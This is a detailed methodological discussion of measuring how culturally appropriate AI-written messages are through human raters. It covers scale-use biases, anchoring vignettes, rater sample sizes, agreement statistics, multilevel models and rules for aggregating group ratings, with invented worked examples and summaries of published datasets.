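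Ratings of a model's messages can depend on how people tend to answer, as well as on what they think of the messages. Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle. If one group scores three messages 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, both averages are 3, but only the first group gives any message full marks. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so they might say yes both to "This message is respectful" and to "This message is disrespectful". Raters may also give higher scores out of politeness, especially if they think the person paying them wrote the messages.

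People also have different standards for the same word. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example that an economy a Yemeni considers moderate may look like destitution to a Kuwaiti. Yes-or-no questions don't avoid this problem, because each rater still decides how bad a message must be before answering no. These standards vary within countries as well as between them, so evaluators should measure them instead of adjusting a country's scores based on its reputation.

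### Translating the scale

Translation can change the meaning of a rating scale. In back-translation, one translator puts the questions into the new language, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates them back. Comparing the result with the original reveals missing words and obvious mistakes.

Back-translation is less good at showing whether a label has become stronger or weaker. An Indonesian translator might render "fairly appropriate" as *cukup pantas*, and a second translator might turn that back into "fairly appropriate". But *cukup* also means "enough", so an Indonesian rater could take the label to mean "acceptable" where an English speaker would see faint praise. A skilled back-translator can also hide a clumsy translation by guessing what the original said. Evaluators should therefore ask a few people from each group to explain every label in their own words and say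 what kind of message would deserve it.

### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues correct for differences in how people use a rating scale by measuring each person's use of it. Respondents answer a question about themselves, then answer it about several imaginary people, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. Everyone rates the same imaginary people, so differences in those ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

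The researchers tested this by asking 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The vignettes described people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and "suffers in silence". Although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, the Chinese respondents reported having more say. After correction, the Mexican respondents had more. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below Moses's.

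To use this method for messages, evaluators would have raters score a few imaginary messages as well as the model's. The vignettes can describe the family's reaction but shouldn't quote any wording, because the same words may be kind in one culture and cold in another. In the invented example below, raters in each place judge a different message, written for their own culture, and everyone within a group gives the same scores.

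| Scores from 1 to 5 | Java | Lagos | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1: the message hurts the family, who avoid the sender | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette 2: the family finds one phrase awkward but soon forgets it | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Vignette 3: the message comforts the family, who thank the sender | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The model's message, raw score | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The model's message, corrected score (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

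The corrected score is the message's position among the vignettes. It is 1 if the message scores below vignette 1, 2 if it ties with vignette 1, 3 if it falls between vignettes 1 and 2, 4 if it ties with vignette 2, and so on up to 7. Raters in Java and Lagos both placed the model's message between the awkward one and the comforting one, so their corrected scores are equal, although the raw score is higher in Java. Seoul has the same raw score as Lagos but a lower corrected score, because raters in Seoul thought their message no better than the awkward one.

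The correction assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the real messages, which would be false if they were more forgiving of an imaginary colleague than of a machine. It also assumes that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level of appropriateness. That is harder to ensure for manners than for drinking water, since avoiding the sender may be a mild rebuke in one place and a lasting break in the relationship in another. If appropriateness means something different in each culture, no correction will make the scores comparable.

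Corrected scores are also only ordinal, so a move from 4 to 5 may not equal a move from 5 to 6. If a rater gives two vignettes the same score or ranks them in an unexpected order, the corrected score may be a range instead of a single value. Ties are more likely on a scale with few points. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for deciding which vignettes to keep. Vignettes add little work, however, because each rater needs to score them only once. For 40 raters, three vignettes add 120 ratings.

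### Tests of measurement invariance

Statistical tests can also detect incomparable scores when raters answer several questions about each message. Measurement invariance means that people from different groups who perceive the same quality give the same answers, apart from chance. Researchers usually test it in stages:

1. The same questions go together in every group.
2. An equal improvement in the underlying quality changes each answer by the same amount in every group.
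3. People who perceive equal quality give equal scores on average.

If invariance holds only up to the second stage, evaluators can compare how strongly two things are related in each group, but not the groups' average scores.

A test for differential item functioning examines one question at a time. Suppose raters in Java and raters in Lagos judge the same English messages against five criteria. Among messages that meet three of four criteria, raters in Java say that 60% also meet the fifth, which is about religious phrases, while raters in Lagos say that 90% do. The gap suggests that the fifth criterion works differently in the two places. Survey researchers often delete such a question, but evaluators of cultural appropriateness should first ask raters about it, because the gap may be a real cultural difference.

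King and colleagues point out that these tests compare each question with the others, which assumes that the others are sound on average. If a group is lenient about everything, no single question stands out and the tests miss the leniency. The tests also usually need hundreds of people per group, so vignettes are more practical for a small pool of raters.

### How many raters one item needs

If a proportion *p* of a group would reject a message, the proportion of *n* randomly chosen raters who reject it has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical size of the error due to chance, and it is largest when opinion is evenly divided. The last column shows how often a small pool would include no one from a minority that objects.

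| Raters from one group | Standard error when half would reject | Chance that nobody objects when 20% of the group would |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

If a group's opinion is evenly split, a sample of 10 raters could easily give a result anywhere from 20% to 80%. Comparing two groups is harder because both results contain error. When opinion is near an even split, two groups of 10 must differ by about 44 percentage points on an item for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and two groups of 30 must differ by about 25 points.

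If 10 raters from each of four groups each judge the same 500 items, they produce 4 × 10 × 500 = 20,000 ratings. At one minute each, the ratings take 333 hours and cost about $4,000 at $12 an hour, before recruitment, translation and platform fees. If marking and explaining raise the average to three minutes, the ratings take 1,000 hours and cost $12,000. Even at one minute per item, each rater works for more than eight hours, or about 17 of the 30-minute sessions that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recommends for marking translations.

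Averaging over 500 items removes much of the chance error in individual ratings, but it doesn't remove the effect of having unusually strict raters. The next table assumes standard deviations of 15 percentage points for differences in rejection rate between raters, 25 points for differences between items, and 40 points for the remaining variation. The squared standard error is then 0.15² divided by the number of raters, plus 0.25² divided by the number of items, plus 0.40² divided by the number of ratings.

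| How one group provides 5,000 ratings | Standard error of its average rejection rate |
|---|---|
| The same 10 raters judge all 500 items | 4.9 points |
| 20 raters judge all of 250 items | 3.8 points |
| 100 raters judge 50 items each, with 10 raters per item | 2.0 points |

The last plan also has 10 raters per item, but the raters vary across items. It is the best of the three for estimating how a group feels about a model, if the evaluator can find and screen 100 people. The number of raters matters less when the same people judge two models, because a strict rater lowers both scores.

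### More items or more raters per item?

Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between covering more items and getting more ratings of each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in machine translation, studies that collected one rating per document ranked systems more stably than studies that collected two ratings per document for half as many documents.

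In simulations, evaluations based on subjective judgements often benefit from more raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings that resembled real ones and compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one. Detecting the difference with one common measure of error took at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, a total of at least 25,000 ratings.

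In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) then examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. Their simulations drew on five sets of ratings, including DICES and D3CODE, and used totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings with 1 to 500 raters per item. For every dataset, at least one measure could distinguish the two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest sufficient total almost always involved more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

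The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended mainly on the measure. If evaluators only want to know how often a model matches the majority's verdict, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. If they want to know how well it matches the full split of opinion, such as 60% for and 40% against, they need many raters per item.

The figure of 1,000 ratings applies to a fairly large difference between models, in which the researchers had mixed 30% noise into the worse model's answers. Smaller differences need more ratings. The best plan for D3CODE under the measure of the full split used 140 raters per item, which leaves only about seven items. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but it can't cover funerals, weddings, complaints and late payments in four cultures.

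Those simulations also treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In a dataset where fixed teams each judged a batch of 20 comments, accounting for the teams raised the required budget fivefold for four of the eight measures. Evaluators can reduce this problem by shuffling raters across items instead of giving each team its own batch.

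None of this work establishes how many raters a cultural group needs. The 2026 study leaves cultural subgroups to future work, and Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, still plan to test the simulations' recommendations on newly collected ratings. Ten raters per group for each item is a reasonable but unproven starting point when a minority's objections matter.

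An evaluator could also collect ratings in two stages. If three raters per group judge all 500 items and 30 new raters per group then judge 50 of them, the four groups provide 12,000 ratings instead of 20,000. The 50 items should include some that the first three raters accepted unanimously, because three raters have about an even chance of missing an objection that 20% of their group shares.

### Removing careless raters without removing minorities

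Some raters click through a task without reading it, and their answers can hide real differences between groups. But a careless rater and a member of a minority may both disagree with most of the pool, so a count of disagreements isn't enough to tell them apart. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls for ways to distinguish variation due to errors from variation due to perspective.

Suppose 10 of the company's 60 raters are Christian, and 100 of the 500 messages end with an Islamic prayer. The Christians reject those 100 messages, everyone else accepts them, and all 60 raters agree about the rest. Each Christian then agrees with the majority 80% of the time. If the company removes everyone whose agreement is below 85%, it loses all 10 Christians, and the rejection rate for those 100 messages falls from 17% to zero. The remaining raters agree perfectly, so the data look better.

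Attention checks are safer if they don't depend on opinion. A check might tell the rater to choose "unsure", or show a message that breaks off mid-word and ask whether it is complete, but it shouldn't ask whether a custom is polite. Checks can also change how people work. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, one check contained obviously wrong AI suggestions. Raters accepted 84% of the AI's suggested marks in the document just before the check and 73% in the document just after it.

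Timing can also help identify careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for suspicious speed and identical answers, not for disagreeing with other raters. Evaluators should use a pilot to set a time limit for each language, because texts differ in length and people read at different speeds. Identical answers are suspicious only if the items vary enough that an attentive person would be unlikely to answer them all alike. Showing a few items twice, some days apart, also helps distinguish careless raters from people with unusual views, who should usually give the same answer both times.

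Requiring unanimity discards disagreement even when every rater is careful. The rule makes sense for a collection of clear errors such as *JuICE*. But if a third of a country's readers would object to a phrase, two independent raters would both object only about 11% of the time. Review by a second person can also take nearly as long as a fresh annotation. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), checking and correcting someone else's marks took only 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese-to-English machine translations, and 2% less for English-to-German.

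Unanimity becomes rarer with more raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about 25% of the items, so requiring unanimity would have discarded about three quarters of the data. The LLM judge in that study also did much better on the items with full agreement, so removing disputed items can make an automatic judge look more reliable than it is.

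Evaluators should write their rules for removing raters before they see any ratings, keep the removed raters' answers, and count how many raters they remove from each group. If including those answers changes a result, they should publish the result with and without them.

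## Separating cultural disagreement from noise

Raters still disagree after evaluators remove the careless ones. Some of this disagreement is chance, because a person who rates the same message twice may give it different scores. Some arises because certain raters are strict about everything or certain messages are hard to judge. To find out whether cultural groups see messages differently, evaluators have to separate these sources of disagreement.

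### What a reliability coefficient measures

Inter-rater reliability is a measure of how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. One common version, Krippendorff's alpha, works with any number of raters, items and answer options:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For yes-or-no ratings, observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings picked at random from all items would differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

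In the invented example below, two raters judge 100 messages and disagree about six of them.

| | Mostly acceptable messages | Evenly mixed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 92 | 47 |
| Both reject | 2 | 47 |
| They disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Share of ratings that are rejections | 5% | 50% |
| Expected disagreement | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Alpha | 1 − 0.06/0.095 = 0.37 | 1 − 0.06/0.50 = 0.88 |

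The raters agree 94% of the time in both columns. Alpha is much lower in the first column because two raters who accept nearly everything would often agree by chance. A model that writes mostly acceptable messages can therefore lower its raters' alpha without the raters doing anything wrong.

Real differences between groups also lower alpha. Among the 60 office workers in the earlier example, 10 Christians reject the 100 messages that end with an Islamic prayer, and everyone else accepts them. If all 60 also reject another 100 of the 500 messages and accept the remaining 300, alpha is 0.84. With 30 Christians instead of 10, it would be 0.76, even though every rater is consistent in both cases. An evaluator who used alpha to measure the quality of ratings would therefore prefer the pool with fewer Christians.

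Alpha can be very low in large, diverse pools. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) computed it for demographic groups among the 104 raters of DICES-350, the US chatbot-safety dataset, and most values were between 0.14 and 0.22. About two thirds of those ratings were "safe", so an alpha of 0.17 means that two raters agree about 63% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may be low because it overcorrects for uneven answers and because a large pool contains many more pairs of raters who can disagree. The second explanation is doubtful because alpha averages over pairs, so adding pairs doesn't lower it by itself. The scoring may also have lowered alpha. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they objected on any one of 16 criteria, so a single strict answer could create a disagreement.

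The ranking of groups by internal agreement also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters had the highest agreement when measured by alpha, but white raters had the highest when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Evaluators should publish a simple percentage of agreement next to alpha, and shouldn't reject cultural ratings just because alpha is low.

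### Comparing agreement within and between groups

If culture affects ratings, people should agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure this with the Group Association Index:

index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

They measure agreement within the group with alpha, and agreement with outsiders with cross-replication reliability, a similar coefficient that compares only pairs of one group member and one outsider. An index near 1 means membership makes little difference, and a higher index means the group has a perspective of its own.

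In the Java example, the Christians agree perfectly with each other, so their alpha is 1. They disagree with everyone else about 100 of the 500 messages, an observed disagreement of 0.20. They reject 40% of messages and the others reject 20%, so ratings paired at random across the two groups would differ 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). Agreement between the groups is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.44 = 0.545, and the index is 1/0.545 = 1.83. Unlike alpha for the whole pool, the index is the same whether the pool includes 10 Christians or 30.

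The table gives some results for DICES-350 and for D3CODE, a dataset of social media comments that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men (DICES-350) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women (DICES-350) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (D3CODE) | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere (D3CODE) | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
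| East Asian region, aged 50 or over (D3CODE) | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they favoured "safe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed more with outsiders than among themselves, which suggests that the category combines people with different views. Older East Asian raters had the highest index in the table even though they didn't agree with each other very much. The index divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, and their agreement with outsiders was even lower. Evaluators should therefore report both levels of agreement along with the index.

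Ordinary significance tests assume that ratings are independent, which is false when one person supplies hundreds of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave each person's ratings intact, recalculate the index, and repeat many times. If only 2% of the shuffles produce an index at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

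Testing many groups still produces some false alarms, about one in 20 at the usual threshold. Six of the eight D3CODE regions had an index significantly above 1, but only the results for North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The index doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others. It also can't easily separate the effects of culture from those of age or gender, because each combination of traits needs enough raters of its own.

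### A rating as a sum of parts

A multilevel model deals with several sources of variation at once. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + group effect + rater effect + item effect + error

Suppose a Christian rater called Maria gives a condolence message 3 out of 5. The model might divide her rating as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | Average rating by the comparison group, here everyone who isn't Christian | 3.6 |
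| Group effect | Christian raters score messages 0.4 lower on average | −0.4 |
| Rater effect | Maria scores messages 0.3 lower than other Christian raters do | −0.3 |
| Item effect | This message scores 0.5 higher than the average message | +0.5 |
| Error | Whatever the other parts leave unexplained | −0.4 |
| Maria's rating | | 3.0 |

The model can divide a rating into its parts because Maria rates many messages and many people rate each message. A single rating would not be enough. The model assumes that the rater effects and the item effects each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the width of each curve. If someone has rated only a few messages, the model pulls that person's estimated effect towards zero, since a few harsh ratings are weak evidence of a harsh rater. For yes-or-no ratings, the model uses the same kind of sum to predict the logarithm of the odds of a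 "yes".

The rater effect is essential because an analysis without one could easily attribute the strictness of a few individuals to their culture. In the earlier calculation of sample sizes, the average rejection rate of 10 people who each judged 500 messages had a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Without a rater effect, the analysis would put it at about 1.3 points.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyzed the offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments in the POPQUORN dataset, using a model with an item effect but no rater effect. It reported that Black raters found comments more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people.

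After Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) added a rater effect in *Who and What?*, no rater trait on its own still had a clear effect. They suggest the rater effect may explain this change, but their model also pushed small, uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so the two analyses differ in more than one way. They did find that older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones, a difference that appears only in certain comments.

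### Testing whether a group term helps

Adding a term to a model almost always improves its fit slightly, even if the term is useless. A likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the observed ratings. To run the test, an evaluator fits the model with and without the group term and doubles the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. For one extra term, a result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

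Saakyan and colleagues ran this test on CREHate, a dataset in which 1,037 people from five English-speaking countries judged whether online posts were hateful. They used each rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map of values as the group term. The five countries belong to only two zones, so the comparison adds one term.

| Model | Log-likelihood without zone | With zone | Doubled difference | p-value |
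|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and items only | −19,518.18 | −19,517.37 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| Plus ethnicity, age and gender | −19,501.37 | −19,497.81 | 7.12 | 0.008 |

Cultural zone didn't improve the model on its own but did once the model included demographics, so an evaluator who tested only culture would have concluded that it didn't matter. Black raters were less likely than white raters from the same zone to call a post hateful. They were probably also more common in the zone that includes South Africa, which would have hidden that zone's greater tendency to call posts hateful.

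The researchers also report the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalizes each extra term by two points. Adding zone worsened the first model's score by 0.38 points and improved the second's by 5.12.

### The same test on eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether this pattern held across safety research. They looked for datasets by following citations from well-known ones and searching major conferences for work on culture and safety. Of the 1,062 records they found, eight qualified. For each of the eight, they compared a model containing demographics with one that also contained cultural zones.

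| Dataset | What raters judged | Did zones improve the model? | Reduction in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | Yes | 4.8% |
| Severity | How upsetting types of harmful content are | Yes | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | 2.1% |
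| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of the rater's own chatbot conversations | Yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | No | −0.3% |

The last column shows how much the unexplained variation between raters falls when zones are added to the model. The average is 4.64% across all eight datasets, but only 2.7% without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames is also the hardest to interpret because its design is nested, so differences between zones may come from differences between the images. PRISM has the same problem.

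The best evidence comes from DICES-990, D3CODE, Severity and CREHate, in which raters from different countries judged the same items. Zones improved the model in all four. D3CODE is less certain because its raters didn't report their ethnicity, so zones may account for some of the effect of ethnicity. The two failures have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of raters came from one zone. In DIVE, zones helped when they were the only group term but added nothing to a model that already included demographics.

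The researchers then tested whether culture changes the effect of age, gender or ethnicity, and found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE. On a five-point scale, women in its English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in its Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive. The estimated difference was 0.07 points in a model that used a single gender effect for all zones. D3CODE is by far the largest of the eight datasets and the only one with balanced ages and genders within zones, so the others may contain similar effects that could not be detected.

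### Finding items that only one group objects to

A group effect shows whether a group is stricter overall, but not which items it objects to. Suppose Christian raters reject 20 messages because they contain Islamic prayers, and Muslim raters reject 20 others because they contain Christian prayers. The group effect is zero because both groups reject the same number, even though they disagree about all 40 messages.

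Saakyan and colleagues look for such items with a separate method. They use the map's two axes, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression, to divide countries into four quadrants. They call an item culturally sensitive if one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe and the others safe. Their method has four steps:

1. Count the raters from each quadrant and how many of them called the item unsafe. Leave out any quadrant with fewer than three raters, or whose raters are all of one gender or age group (or, where the data allow, one ethnicity).
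2. For each remaining quadrant, calculate the probability that a majority of its people would call the item unsafe. Before any votes, treat every possible share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
3. Multiply one quadrant's probability by the probabilities that each of the others would call the item safe. The result is that quadrant's sensitivity score. Repeat this for every quadrant.
4. Flag the item if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5.

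Step 2 is easy to do by hand. If *k* of *n* raters say "unsafe", the probability equals the chance of getting at most *k* heads in *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table shows two worked examples, each with two quadrants.

| Unsafe votes | Probability for first quadrant | Probability for second quadrant | Second quadrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 and 5 of 5 | (1/2)⁹ = 0.002 | 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 0.984 | 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98 |
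| 0 of 3 and 2 of 3 | (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625 | 11/16 = 0.6875 | 0.6875 × 0.9375 = 0.64 |

The first row shows real votes on a D3CODE comment that began "Disgusting!" and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries objected, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. In the second row, just six votes are enough to flag the item at the 0.5 threshold, though not at 0.7.

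Between 11% and 14% of items passed the 0.5 threshold in DIVE, DICES-990, D3CODE and CREHate. In Severity, two of 66 items (3%) passed, and NLPositionality had only nine usable items. The average share of items that passed across the six datasets was 10.5% at a threshold of 0.5, 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

Chance probably accounts for some of the flags. Suppose two quadrants don't differ, and 30% of people in each would call a certain kind of item unsafe. With three raters from each, the method would still flag 17% of such items at the 0.5 threshold and 2% at 0.7. With 20 raters from each, it would flag about 3% at 0.5. Evaluators can estimate the chance rate in their own data by shuffling raters between groups and recounting the flags. DICES-990 averages 52 raters per item and kept more of its flags than any other dataset, with 7.5% of items still above 0.7, so some of the differences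 are probably real.

A group's strictness can also produce flags. On most of the rating scales, the researchers counted any score above the lowest as "unsafe", so an item could be flagged if one group found it slightly offensive and the others found it harmless. In D3CODE, raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries scored comments 0.27 points higher on average than raters from secular, self-expression countries. They were the only group to object to 289 of the 485 flagged items. Some of those flags may reflect a general reluctance to use the lowest score, which anchoring vignettes could help to check.

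The 10% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and probably too high. It is a share of all items, not just unsafe ones. But even the stricter 3% would matter to a company that sends millions of messages, and people from each group could usefully discuss the flagged items.

### Individuals differ more than groups

Cultural zones improve predictions reliably but only slightly. In the model that Saakyan and colleagues fitted to D3CODE, zones explain about 1% of the variation in ratings. The largest gap between two zones, African-Islamic and Confucian, is 0.49 points on the five-point scale. By comparison, two people picked at random from the same zone differ in general strictness by about 0.72 points on average.

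*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar imbalance in the same ratings, using a different statistical model. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Yet 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. With more than 4,000 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so evaluators should always report its size.

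The remaining differences between groups aren't purely cultural either. Raters from China gave much lower scores than those from any other country. Davani and colleagues point out that this could reflect local norms or the particular people in the pool, more than two thirds of whom were aged 30 to 50.

The quadrants are also coarse. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the quadrants combine countries as different as those of Confucian East Asia and Orthodox Europe, and that the World Values Survey, which the map is based on, doesn't cover every country. Coarse groups could make culture look less important than it is, because cultural differences between countries in the same quadrant count as individual differences.

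Rater demographics can have a large effect even when they explain little of the variance in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and error combined, but the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white rater. The share of variance explained by demographics also depends on which items the evaluators choose. A set that mixes harmless tweets with vicious ones will have a lot of variation between items, which makes differences between raters look small.

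### Personal values as predictors

If individuals differ so much within groups, evaluators might do better to measure individual characteristics. Moral values are the best studied of these. The D3CODE raters filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including Care (avoiding emotional and physical harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Differences in these two concerns statistically accounted for a small part of the regional differences in ratings.

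Davani and colleagues then split each rater's Care score into the average for that person's country and the person's distance from it. A rater one point above the national average gave offensiveness scores 0.14 points higher. The estimate for the national average was larger, at 0.27 points, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant, partly because the data cover only 21 countries. Davani and colleagues concluded that individual values matter more. The evidence for the individual effect is stronger, but the study doesn't show that a country's shared values are unimportant.

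Maurer and colleagues found further support for Care by randomly splitting the D3CODE raters into two equal groups and fitting the same kind of model to each. Care was the only rater trait that had a clear effect by itself in both groups. Age, gender and country mattered only in combination with each other, with other traits or with features of the text. About half of all the clear effects appeared in both groups, so a demographic pattern found in one pool of raters may not hold in another.

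Raters' moral values are related to their region, but only partly. Davani and colleagues sorted the D3CODE raters into six clusters with similar moral values. The cluster that strongly endorsed every moral concern came mostly from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, while the small cluster that endorsed them least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. The other four clusters each had their own mix of values. A rater pool could therefore cover many countries and still miss people with an unusual combination of values.

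However, questionnaires about raters have limited power to explain their disagreements. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI together explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between these traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The researchers deliberately chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, which limits how much any trait could explain, but values clearly don't account for most of the differences between people.

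People's past ratings may reveal more about how they judge texts than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. The models usually did better when given an identifier for each rater than when given only a demographic description. An identifier lets a model learn a person's rating habits, including those that no questionnaire covers.

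### What this means for recruiting and assigning raters

Each group needs enough raters for differences between individual raters to average out. In D3CODE, individual strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points within zones. With three raters from each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.52 points from this source alone. That is more than the largest gap between zones, so three raters per group are too few to show that one culture is stricter than another. With 30 raters from each group, the standard error falls to 0.17.

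Evaluators who measure raters' values should be careful about adjusting comparisons between places for those values. If people in one place object more because their culture teaches them to care more about harm, the adjustment removes part of the cultural difference the evaluators set out to measure. It is safer to report the comparison with and without the adjustment.

Raters' values can't replace group membership for judging cultural appropriateness, because someone can share a community's values without knowing its customs. All the evidence above concerns harm, offence and stereotypes, which anyone can have an opinion about. Judging appropriateness requires local knowledge, so group membership should matter more for it than for offensiveness, though none of these studies tested that.

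How evaluators assign items to raters also affects whether a model can separate cultural disagreement from noise. In one of the hate-speech datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, Hindu raters happened to receive more texts full of slang and misspellings, which they tended to rate as not hateful. This made them seem to react differently to such texts. Random assignment within each group makes such imbalances less likely. Maurer and colleagues also recommend collecting extra ratings where a particular group has most at stake, such as ratings by women of different backgrounds for texts containing slurs against women.

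All of this analysis requires evaluators to keep every individual rating, with identifiers for the rater, the item and the batch in which the item appeared. The four datasets that Maurer and colleagues used didn't include batch identifiers, so they couldn't check whether the batch made a difference.

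## Turning group ratings into a score and a decision

Even with every individual rating, evaluators need an aggregation rule to decide whether a company should send a message. The rule turns the ratings into one label or score. Two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same ratings, so choosing a rule partly means choosing whose objections count.

### One set of ratings, six rules

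Suppose 100 raters (70 from group A, 20 from group B and 10 from group C) judge a response that a model wrote for a mixed audience. The response seems inappropriate to 7 raters in A (10% of the group), 8 in B (40%) and 8 in C (80%). The company expects 20% of its users to come from A, 30% from B and 50% from C. It rejects a response that scores above 50%, except under the any-vote rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
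|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 23 of 100 raters | 23% | Accept |
| Any single vote | One objection is enough, and there are 23 | – | Reject |
| Equal weight per group | (10% + 40% + 80%) / 3 | 43% | Accept |
| Weight by expected users | 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% | 54% | Reject |
| Worst-off group | Group C alone | 80% | Reject |
| Full distribution | 10%, 40% and 80%, reported separately | – | None |

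The decision depends on the limit as well as the rule. If the company lowered the limit to 30%, the response would pass only under the pooled majority rule, and at 20% it would fail under every rule that gives a verdict.

### What speaks for each rule

A pooled majority is simple, and a few careless raters can't change it much. It also estimates public opinion well if the pool resembles the public. In this example, group A makes up 70% of the raters but only 20% of the users, so the 23% mostly reflects which group was easiest to recruit.

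Even in a well-matched pool of raters, the majority can overrule everyone else. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups decide what is unsafe, and found that most groups object to some content that the majority vote labels safe. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that averaging "presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". Some benchmark makers have collected evidence of disagreement but not used it. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the explanations in Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday norms, show people reasoning in different ways, but that its makers still train models on the most common answers.

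The any-vote rule suits rare and serious errors because it misses the fewest, but it works badly with a large pool of raters. If each rater has a 2% chance of objecting by mistake, a pool of three will flag 6% of flawless responses and a pool of 100 will flag 87%. Evaluators can keep most of the benefit by reviewing a response again after a single objection instead of failing it immediately.

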